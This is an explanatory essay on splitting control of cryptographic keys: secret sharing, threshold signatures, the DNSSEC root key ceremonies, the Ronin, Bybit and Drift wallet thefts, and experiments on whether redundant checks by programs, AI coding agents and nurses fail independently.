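Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three shares are the values of the line 7 + 5x at x = 1, 2 and 3. These are 12, 17 and 22, which reduce to 12, 0 and 5.

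If the first and third holders meet, they have the points (1, 12) and (3, 5). The slope between them is (5 − 12) / (3 − 1), or −7/2. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, so the slope is 10/2 = 5. Subtracting the slope from the value at x = 1 gives the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

The first holder knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 12 modulo 17. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 9, and if it were 16, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. The remainders matter because with ordinary positive numbers, the holder could tell from a share of 12 that the secret was no larger than 12. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for a 3-of-n rule.

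No amount of computing power helps someone with too few shares, because those shares don't contain the missing information. But the basic scheme does not check that holders report their shares truthfully. If the third holder reports 6 instead of 5, the pair will calculate a secret of 15. The liar can work out that the false share added 8 and subtract it to recover the real secret, while the honest holder is left with the wrong number. Later versions publish check values that expose a false share.

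A more serious weakness is that the secret exists whole before the dealer splits it, and again when the holders recombine it. An intruder on a computer that holds the whole secret can copy it without having any shares. States that split the key to encrypted model weights would face the same problem, because the chips that run a model have to work on the decrypted weights.

### Signing without reassembling the key

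Threshold signatures remove the moment of reassembly. In FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020 and a cryptography group of the Internet Research Task Force specified in 2024, the holders produce a signature together while each keeps their share private. FROST makes Schnorr signatures, which have a simple central formula:

z = r + c × s

Here s is the private key, r is a random number used once, and c is a number that anyone can compute from the message and some public values. Because the formula only multiplies the key by a known number and adds, each holder can compute a part.

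In the example above, the line formula recovers the key from the first and third shares by multiplying the first by 10 and the third by 8. Modulo 17, 10 × 12 becomes 1 and 8 × 5 becomes 6, which add up to the key, 7. Now let c be 4. The first holder picks the random number 2 and sends 2 + 4 × 1 = 6. The third picks 9 and sends 9 + 4 × 6 = 33, which becomes 16. The two parts add up to 22, which becomes 5. A single signer with the whole key and the random number 11 would have computed 11 + 4 × 7 = 39, which also becomes 5. The holders have made the same signature without any computer ever holding the whole key, and each holder's random number kept their share hidden.

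The full protocol gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message and the group of signers, so an attacker cannot combine pieces of several sessions into a forgery. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so no dealer is needed. FROST gives up some reliability, because if one of the chosen signers sends a bad part, the attempt fails and the others have to start again without that signer.

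A multi-signature scheme splits nothing. Each holder has a complete key, and a program counts the signatures.

| | Secret sharing | Threshold signature | Multi-signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | One, in shares | One, in shares | One per holder |
| Where the whole key exists | Wherever holders reassemble it | Nowhere, if they generated it jointly | There is no common key |
| What enforces the threshold | Mathematics | Mathematics | A program |
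| What an outsider sees | Nothing | One ordinary signature | Which keys signed |
| How to remove a holder | Issue new shares, destroy old ones | Issue new shares, destroy old ones | Edit the program's list |

Multi-signature makes it easier to hold people to account, because the record shows whose keys approved an action. Its weak point is the program that checks the signatures, since anyone who can edit its list of signers can override them. Thieves have also robbed multi-signature wallets by tricking the real signers. A threshold signature works with any system that expects a single signature, and it has no such list to edit. But the holders must all run the same protocol, usually with software from a few shared libraries.

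### Flaws in the shared software

Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets have mostly used a different signature scheme, ECDSA, whose formula includes a division. The parties therefore cannot just add their parts together to make a signature. Threshold versions are much more complex, with the parties computing on one another's encrypted numbers and proving that they followed the rules.

In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, a company that makes cryptocurrency custody software, disclosed a set of flaws they named BitForge. Wallets built on two widely used protocols, GG18 and GG20, did not check that each party's encryption key was properly formed. A malicious party could supply a malformed key and learn the other parties' shares of the signing key piece by piece, in some versions within 16 signatures. A third protocol, Lindell17, requires the parties to stop after a failed signature, but some wallets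 continued, so an attacker could extract about one bit of the signing key from each attempt and have all of it after 256. Fireblocks counted more than 15 affected wallet providers. Coinbase, Zengo and Binance had fixed their software by the time of the disclosure.

The security firm Verichains presented another set of attacks, TSSHOCK, the same month. Several open-source libraries had weakened one of the proofs, for example by repeating it too few times or by encoding its inputs ambiguously. A single malicious party could again extract the whole key while appearing to the others to behave normally. Binance and other maintainers patched their libraries, but this protects only wallets that install the patches.

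Flaws of this kind turn a k-of-n rule into a 1-of-n rule. With a 5% risk per holder, a 3-of-5 rule should fail 0.12% of the time, but with such a flaw it would fail 22.6% of the time, more than four times as often as a single key. If five companies ran the same faulty library, being on different continents with separate staff and buildings would not protect them.

### How the root key ceremonies work

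The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that resolvers, the computers that look up names, can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root. Resolvers use a stored copy of the root's public key to verify the keys of .org, then use those to verify the keys of example.org.

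Since 2010, ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has held ceremonies to use the matching private key. The root has two kinds of key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), ICANN operates the key-signing key, which signs only other keys, and the American company Verisign operates the zone-signing key, which signs all the other records in the root.

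Splitting the keys between Verisign and ICANN separates their duties, but it is not a 2-of-2 rule. A thief with Verisign's key could sign false root records directly, and a thief with ICANN's key could approve their own zone-signing key and use it to sign them. The split does limit the damage if Verisign's key is stolen, because Verisign replaces it every quarter and the stolen one soon expires, whereas replacing ICANN's key means changing the stored copy in resolvers all over the world.

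ICANN keeps the key-signing key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each, a tamper-resistant computer called a hardware security module holds the key and signs with it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), issued by the part of ICANN that manages the root, sets two thresholds:

| Task | Who must take part | Wrongful approval, at 5% risk each | Wrongful refusal, at 5% absence each |
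|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on the device | 3 of 7 crypto officers | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| Restore a backup | 5 of 7 recovery key share-holders | 0.0006% | 0.38% |

The percentages are illustrative and apply the formula for independent key-holders. The two rules have opposite priorities: the rule for using the device tolerates absences because the operator needs it four times a year, while the rule for restoring a backup favours security because a restore should almost never be needed. Each site has its own seven officers, and none of the officers or share-holders may be affiliated with ICANN, Verisign or Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), the ICANN affiliate that formally operates the key.

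At a typical ceremony, staff with separate roles open the safes. *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA's description of the volunteers' duties, explains that each officer brings a physical key that opens a safe-deposit box containing a smartcard. At least three officers' cards go into the device one at a time, and enough officers must stay in the room while it is on. Staff check that a digital fingerprint of the keys Verisign submitted matches the one Verisign sent, and the device then signs the keys for the coming quarter. The officers watch and afterwards attest publicly to what they saw.

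The policy prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. The cards never leave the site, and the boxes, safes and witnesses protect them, so security doesn't depend on the PIN. An officer therefore contributes a metal key and serves as a witness, but holds no secret.

The backup uses real secret sharing. The device exports the signing key in encrypted form, and the operator keeps the encrypted copies in its safes. A threshold scheme divides the key that decrypts them among the seven share-holders, who must prove once a year that they still have their shares. Recovering the signing key takes both an encrypted copy and five shares, so neither conspiring share-holders nor a burglar who stole a copy could do it alone.

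### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony at El Segundo, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* dates the ceremony to 16 February, four days late. The delay did no harm, because the existing signatures lasted until the end of March. No number of officers could have signed anything while the safe was shut, because all of their cards and all of the devices were behind two doors.

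The pandemic was a much bigger test, because travel restrictions in the spring of 2020 stopped nearly all the officers at both sites from attending. If each officer were independently absent 5% of the time, the chance of a single site losing five of its seven would be roughly one in 170,000. Officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who held the April ceremony in California while the officers watched by video. The officers had consented by handing over the keys, but they could no longer stop the signing by walking out of the room.

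That ceremony signed keys for three quarters instead of one, as did the next in February 2021, so the two covered eighteen months. The operator had added this option to its rules on 7 April 2020, sixteen days before first using it. Signing ahead protects against wrongful refusal but somewhat reduces the officers' control, because once the signatures exist, the operator can release them without asking the officers again.

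### The change to a new key

The pandemic also delayed the replacement of the root key. According to its slides for NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, ICANN had first changed the key in 2018 and was preparing a second change for 2021, but the volunteers could not travel. It generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the maker of the devices was discontinuing that model. ICANN generated the replacement, KSK-2024, on a different maker's devices in April 2024.

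A resolver that updates its trusted keys automatically accepts a new key only after the old key's signature has covered it for 30 days. ICANN allowed far longer. According to the timetable in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, it published KSK-2024 in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Before the change, ICANN found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key.

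ICANN completed the switch to the new key as planned, according to its 15 October announcement, which Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relayed in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN said it had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them. It will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. By then that key will have signed for eight years, though the policy expects a key to be in use for about five. Two common causes, a virus and a discontinued product, account for most of the difference.

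### What the volunteers share

The officers come from different countries and employers, and a thief would find it hard to corrupt three of them, but they all depend on one operator. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) describes PTI as an ICANN affiliate that uses ICANN's facilities, property and staff. That operator owns the safes, employs the people who open them and keeps the officers' cards.

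The root key system also has an override path, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) sets out. If signatures are about to expire and the officers cannot attend, staff may drill open the safe-deposit boxes on camera and sign without the officers. If neither site is usable, staff may generate a temporary key elsewhere. These provisions are sensible, because without them a second pandemic could break DNSSEC for everyone who relies on it. But they also mean that the operator is physically able to sign without any outside consent.

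The officers can still detect abuse, because a drilled box is obvious to its owner. The policy singles out "undetected theft" of the key as completely unacceptable. A temporary key is also useless until resolvers' operators or software suppliers choose to trust it, but misuse of the existing key has no such check, since resolvers already accept whatever it signs. IANA (2026) reports that auditors have passed the root key's controls without exception sixteen times in a row, which is good evidence that staff follow the procedures. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the procedures include drilling the boxes in an emergency.

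Both sites, ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all in the United States, so an American court order or emergency measure could reach all of them at once. Officers from abroad also need permission to enter the country. In this respect, control of the root key is less independent than control of the Thor missiles was, because no second government can refuse.

*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram that the US government published in 2008 while deciding how to sign the root, shows an alternative that would have gone further, with several root key operators each holding a share of the key. If the operators had been in different countries, no government could have acted alone. But several institutions would have had to cooperate for every signing, and the jammed safe and the pandemic suggest that this might often have failed.

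The officers also share equipment. The policy gives separate backup methods for each maker's devices, so a flaw in one maker's product could expose a key at both sites. Everyone in the room follows the same script and looks at the same screen. ICANN publishes the scripts, software and recordings, so outsiders can find a mistake the witnesses missed, though perhaps only after the device has signed.

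### When the mathematics fails

Every arrangement for sharing a signature key assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The root's public key, which is stored in resolvers around the world, is a 2048-bit RSA key. Anyone who could find the two prime factors of one published number would have the private key without needing the officers, safes or shares. Verisign's zone-signing key also uses RSA, so a method for factoring such numbers would defeat the separation between the two organisations too.

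In Shamir's scheme, only the shares themselves are immune to such a discovery. The scheme cannot protect a secret that an attacker can calculate from public information. It also doesn't protect shares in transit. If a share is sent over an encrypted connection, an eavesdropper who recorded the traffic could read it years later if the encryption were broken.

This stopped being a remote possibility in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithm. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST,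 which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Outsiders have tried to work out what is broken. Three days after the National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum methods, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, another basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Ryan Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that the wording shows this, because the agency already preferred larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. Hurst's objection weakens the inference but doesn't show that the curves are safe. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography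 Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

If Valsorda is right, threshold signatures are highly vulnerable. All five versions in the FROST specification use elliptic curves, and four of those curves are about 256 bits. The root key would remain safe for now, though it is shorter than the RSA keys that the NSA specified for national security systems even before the discovery.

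The operator has a disaster procedure for a key that someone has derived mathematically. Staff would choose a new algorithm, generate a new key and publish it. Distributing that key would be much harder. KSK-2024 took two and a half years from generation to first use, and resolvers accepted it automatically because the old key had signed it. A broken key's signature could not be trusted, so the new key would have to arrive through software updates and manual changes. Post-quantum signatures are also large, and DNS works best with small messages. The smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for the present root key. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) records a consultation on changing the root's algorithm, which closed in April and drew responses ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

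Moving everyone to the new standards would replace one common cause of failure with another, because ML-DSA and its companion for encryption, ML-KEM, both rely on the difficulty of lattice problems. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer schemes can also fail. In July 2026, researchers using an Anthropic model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No production system was using HAWK.

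A safer design accepts a message only if it carries two valid signatures that rest on different mathematics, such as one from RSA and one from ML-DSA. This applies a 2-of-2 rule to mathematical assumptions instead of people. Multi-signature schemes can spread the risk further by giving each holder a different algorithm, so that an attacker who breaks one algorithm can forge only one holder's consent. A threshold signature cannot do this, because all of its shares belong to one key.

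## Thefts from wallets that needed several signatures: Ronin, Bybit and Drift

Thieves took about $2.3 billion in total from three cryptocurrency businesses: Ronin in March 2022, Bybit in February 2025 and Drift in April 2026. They didn't break any cryptography, and the programs that enforced each business's multi-signature rule counted the signatures correctly. But the people and machines that produced the signatures shared weaknesses, so a single operation could collect as many signatures as the rule required.

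### Ronin: five signatures from one intrusion

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity, and a company called Sky Mavis runs much of it. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain through a bridge, a program that held their deposits. Each withdrawal needed signatures from any five of nine validators, computers that check and sign transactions. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, according to the company's own account in Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). A thief inside Sky Mavis would still have needed one signature from outside.

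That signature came from a validator belonging to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO allowed the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022 an intruder who had got into Sky Mavis's systems used that permission to obtain the fifth signature. The alert describes all five keys as hacked, but by its own account the intruder did not have to break into the DAO.

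The thief withdrew 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital dollar, worth around $540 million in total at the time.

At the 5% annual risk from the earlier examples, a 5-of-9 rule with nine independent operators would have about a 0.003% chance of failing in a year, which gives an effective number of 3.4 keys. When one company controls four of the validators, a thief needs to compromise that company and any one of the other five. The chance of that is 1.1% a year, and the effective number drops to 1.5. The old permission removed the need to compromise another validator, so the effective number was one.

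Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind or got stuck while synchronising. If each validator were unavailable 5% of the time, an 8-of-9 rule would block about 7% of withdrawals, compared with 0.003% for 5-of-9. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight anyway. Under that threshold, the same intruder with the same old permission would also have needed three of the four remaining validators, and the effective number would have been about three and a half.

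The company called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to expand to 21, and eventually to more than 100, but adding validators helps only if other organisations run them.

Ronin's later review, *Back to Building*, traces the intrusion to one employee who fell for a targeted phishing attack. According to the review, Sky Mavis also had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The company discovered the theft six days after it happened, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. On 14 April 2022 the FBI attributed it to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking organisation, and the US Treasury sanctioned the address that had received the money.

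### Bybit: three executives and one web page

Bybit is a large cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. No single person at Bybit could make such a transfer, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the wallet needed at least three signatures.

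The executives had separate keys but used the same web page, which belonged to Safe, a supplier of free wallet software. Earlier that month, attackers had taken over the laptop of a Safe developer, one of very few staff with high-level access, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The attackers altered the page to show Bybit's executives the transfer they expected while sending a different transaction to their signing devices.

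Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, found the altered code in the browser records of all three signers' computers and found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Sikder (2025) reports in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that someone inserted the code two days before the theft and removed it two minutes after it.

The transaction that the executives signed replaced the program that counted their signatures with one that the thieves controlled. It moved no money itself, but it let the thieves empty the wallet without any more signatures from the executives. Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

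Each executive had a second screen, on the device that held the key, but sources disagree about whether it could have prevented the theft. Fierman, an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, faults the executives for approving the transaction without checking its full details on the device. But *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that most users would have found the changes nearly impossible to spot, because the device shows long strings of code.

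Rivas and colleagues compared the real and false requests and found them easy to confuse. One setting in the false request was a warning sign because it let outside code act with the wallet's own powers, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting five weeks earlier. A very careful signer might have stopped the theft, but a safeguard that depends on people reading code is unlikely to work in routine use.

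The industry calls this blind signing. Ledger, which makes signing devices, compares it to signing a blank cheque. A blind signature still proves that the key-holder took part, but it adds no judgement about the action.

If the page was as likely to be compromised as any one key-holder, and nobody could detect the deception, the effective number of keys was one. If each executive had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing, the number would rise only to 1.1, because all three would still miss the fraud 73% of the time. The effective number may also have been below one. Suppose five Safe developers could each have altered the page, and each had a 5% risk of being compromised. The chance that at least one would be compromised is 22.6%, which gives an effective number of 0.5. Bybit's executives used shared software partly because several people had to see and sign the same transaction,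 so dividing control gave the thieves an additional place to attack.

### Drift: two consents collected in advance

Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A Security Council of five members controlled its administrator powers, and any two members could transfer those powers immediately. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. But Solana also has a feature, meant for people who sign offline, that keeps a signature valid indefinitely. Only whoever controls that feature can cancel the signature, even if the signer wants to withdraw it.

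*Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, reconstructs how the attackers used this. By 23 March 2026 they had advance signatures from two council members. On 27 March Drift moved to a new council with one member replaced, which voided those signatures. By 30 March the attackers had enough new ones. BlockSec suggests that the changeover may have helped them, because members expect unusual administrative requests during one.

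On 1 April, about a minute after Drift had made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attackers submitted the signatures and became the administrator. They made Drift accept their own nearly worthless token as security for loans, set the token's price themselves and relaxed the withdrawal limits. They then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, while Drift later counted $295.7 million. The loss was about half of the exchange's assets, according to *Op risk data*, a column in the trade publication Risk.net.

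How the attackers got the signatures is less clear. Two days after the theft, BlockSec thought the attackers had misled the two members about what they were signing. Drift said in a statement on 5 April that people posing as a trading firm had met several of its contributors at conferences in different countries over six months, worked with them and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared code and a test app, which may have infected two contributors' devices. The members may have misread a request, or malicious software may have shown them a false one. Either way, one fake business partner had access to several people around the council.

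Drift's rule would have been weak even if its five members had been fully independent. A thief able to choose any two of them would have succeeded 2.3% of the time, for an effective number of only 1.3. If half of each member's risk came from shared causes such as the fake firm, the effective number falls to about 1.2. Requiring a third signature would have raised it to 2.3 if the members were independent, but would barely have improved it if they shared that much risk.

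The early evidence for North Korean involvement was the way the money moved, which the analytics firm Elliptic found consistent with earlier North Korean activity, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). In its 5 April statement, Drift attributed the theft to a group known as UNC4736 with "medium-high" confidence. According to The Hacker News (2026), it did so because the money used to prepare the theft came from the thieves who robbed Radiant Capital in 2024, and because the invented identities overlapped with known North Korean ones. Drift said the people who attended the conferences were not North Koreans.

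In June, Drift (2026) reported that Mandiant, which it had hired to investigate, had "conclusively attributed" the attack to a different North Korean group, UNC6862. The FBI named the culprits in the Ronin and Bybit thefts, but this attribution comes from Drift's account of Mandiant's findings.

The estimates for the three cases assume a 5% risk for each key-holder or operator:

| | Ronin | Bybit | Drift |
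|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 5 of 9 | 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Shared element | One company's systems | One supplier's web page | One fake business partner |
| Override path | A permission that nobody withdrew | Supplier's staff could change what signers saw | New administrator could relax every limit at once |
| Effective number if independent | 3.4 | Up to 3 | 1.3 |
| Effective number in practice | 1 | About 1 | About 1.2 |

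### What would have stopped each theft

Most of the proposed remedies would have stopped one or two of these thefts and done little about the rest.

| Remedy | Ronin | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate display of what is being signed | No | Yes, if signers used it | Probably, if the members were misled |
| Different devices and software | Only with different operators | Yes | Perhaps |
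| Delay with alerts | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes, if someone was watching | Yes |
| Expiring consents | Yes | No | Only with a short expiry |
| Fewer administrator powers | Would have limited the loss | Yes | Would have limited the loss |

A separate display addresses Bybit's problem most directly. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends using a second, secure computer to independently calculate the transaction's digital fingerprint, so that signers can compare it with the one on their device. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) likewise recommends validating every transaction through several independent channels. Drift has since adopted a rule that signers must check the transaction's content outside the main signing interface. A separate display would not have helped at Ronin, because validators sign automatically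 and nobody would have seen it.

Ledger and others are also promoting standards that turn transactions into readable text. A participant in the forum discussion *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* doubts that this will solve much, because users still have to understand what they read. The text can also be false if an attacker controls its source. If Safe's altered page had supplied it, the executives would have read a clear description of a different transaction from the one they were signing.

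*The Bybit Breach*, by Cobo, a company that sells custody services, proposes that signers use different devices and interfaces and work in different places. Different interfaces would probably have prevented the Bybit theft even if nobody had noticed anything wrong, because signatures count together only if they approve the same transaction. An executive using different software would have signed the real transfer, and the false one would have been one signature short. Working in different places would not have helped, since Zhou signed from his home in Singapore on the same altered page as his colleagues.

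A delay between approval and action gives someone time to object. Drift had no such delay, and the thieves took everything within minutes of becoming administrator. According to times from BlockSec and from Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026), Drift paused the exchange almost two and a half hours after the takeover. A one-day delay on changes of administrator would have been many times longer than that.

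However, a delay only helps if somebody watches the list of pending actions and recognises a bad one. Bybit and Ronin discovered their thefts because money was missing, which would not happen until the delay had ended. At Ronin, six days passed before a customer complained, so a one-day delay would probably have run out unnoticed. Drift's new rules therefore combine delays with real-time alerts.

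A delay effectively makes whoever is watching another key-holder, whose silence counts as consent. In the estimate for Drift where the members share half of their risk, an independent watcher who caught and cancelled four in five wrongful changes would raise the effective number from about 1.2 to 1.7, much more than a third signature would. The watcher would need the power to cancel changes, and could use it to obstruct legitimate ones. A sensible rule would let administrators tighten limits immediately but make them wait to loosen them.

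A delay worked on a small scale after the Drift theft. The Wormhole bridge held up two of the thieves' transfers, worth about $5 million at Drift's prices, until late July. Drift could trace most of the rest, about $293 million in four wallets, but could not get it back.

Expiring consents would have helped at Ronin and Drift, where people had consented too far ahead. If the DAO's standing permission had ended in December 2021, the Ronin thief would have been one signature short. At Drift, a one-week limit would have made no difference, because the attackers obtained their second set of signatures after the council changed on 27 March and used them on 1 April. Solana's usual limit of a few minutes would have forced them to deceive two people at almost the same moment, which is harder but not impossible for someone who already knows both. Drift has since disabled non-expiring signatures for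 its council. The drawback is that signers in different time zones, or with keys in a vault, have to coordinate.

The last remedy is to reduce what the signatures can authorize. Rivas and colleagues point out that Bybit's wallet had far more functions than it needed. A simpler wallet that could only transfer funds could not have replaced its own program, so the false transaction would have failed with any number of signatures. Cobo adds that Bybit could have restricted transfers to a list of approved addresses. Drift's administrator could change prices, accepted assets and withdrawal limits at once, so two signatures were enough to disable every other safeguard. Ronin's redesigned bridge requires human approval for withdrawals as large as the stolen ones. However, the owners of a restricted wallet may be unable to repair a fault in it without moving everything to a new one.

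### The wallets that held

These cases show how shared authorization can fail but not how often it does. A successful theft of this size is public within days because anyone can see the money move, but an attempt that fails because one signer refuses may leave no public trace. Trail of Bits describes similar breaches at WazirX, which lost $230 million, and Radiant Capital, which lost about $50 million. Nobody in this literature reports how many comparable wallets thieves attacked without success, or even how many are in use. The New York Times says only that Safe's software is "widely used".

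The failure rate can't be estimated without knowing how many comparable wallets exist. Five thefts in roughly four years would mean an annual risk of 1.25% per wallet if there were 100 such wallets, and 0.0125% if there were 10,000. A risk of 1.25% would be alarming for a system that guards something irreplaceable, while 0.0125% might be better than most alternatives. The cases also don't show that a single key would have been safer, since an intruder in Sky Mavis's systems could have stolen one key more easily than five signatures.

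A count of surviving wallets would need careful reading too, because it would include, as successes for multi-signature security, wallets that survived because the thieves had not targeted them. The altered code on Safe's page acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other, unidentified address. For two days, everyone else who approved transactions through that page relied on a display that the thieves controlled, but lost nothing.

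Even without knowing the total number of cases, we can take some evidence from the thefts about how shared authorization fails. The Ronin and Bybit thieves did not have to defeat each key-holder separately, and the Drift thieves may not have had to either. But investigators attribute all three thefts to groups working for one government, whose hackers specialise in deceiving employees. According to published accounts, none of the key-holders knowingly conspired, so the cases provide almost no evidence of how often people who are supposed to check one another agree to cheat.

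## Experiments on whether a second check is independent

The wallet thefts show that key-holders can fail together, but not how often they do. Researchers have measured shared failures in other settings where a second checker is meant to catch the first one's mistakes: software, hospital wards, pollution audits and, more recently, AI models that review other models' work. The second check usually helped less than it would have if the two checks were independent, and in one hospital it may not have helped at all. In the pollution audits, changing who chose and paid the checker made a large difference.

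### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Designers of critical systems sometimes have separate teams each write a version of the same program, then run the versions side by side and compare the outputs. In the 1980s Swedish railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs, and the lights turned red whenever the two disagreed. This is a 2-of-2 rule with a safe default. Such designs assume that programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

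Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a trusted reference program.

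The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, and the data would have supported a far higher one.

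About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and all the common faults they had analysed occurred at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working alone make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested.

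An effective number of keys can be calculated from the published counts. Suppose two programs chosen at random act as key-holders, and a wrongful approval occurs whenever both fail on the same input. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. The average pair failed together on 13 in a million, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. The effective number of keys is therefore ln(0.000013) / ln(0.000702) = 1.55, so the second program added a little over half a key.

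This conversion may understate the protection because it counts every joint failure as a wrongful approval, although two programs that got different wrong results might have disagreed visibly. It may also overstate the protection because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which both programs fail. The second program is still useful despite the low effective number, since the pair failed together only one fifty-fourth as often as a single program did. In the beta-factor model, only 1.8% of the risk is shared, but this share accounts for most joint failures because programs this good almost never fail together by coincidence.

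In that experiment, students wrote programs of at most about a thousand lines for a single problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with AI systems as the programmers. Five coding tools, running models from several companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs took the same shortcut of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's tool or a different language did not reliably prevent this.

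Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173. Voting gave little protection when two members of a trio shared a flaw. More than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed, but the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, nearly as many as the worst trio's 419.

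### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals commonly require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the patient, drug and dose without knowing what the first concluded. In a "primed" check, the first nurse supplies the answer, for instance by reading out the dose, and the second confirms it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, warns that a completed form does not show which kind of check took place.

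Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in one hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses double-checked more than 90% of these, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent, and nearly all the rest were primed.

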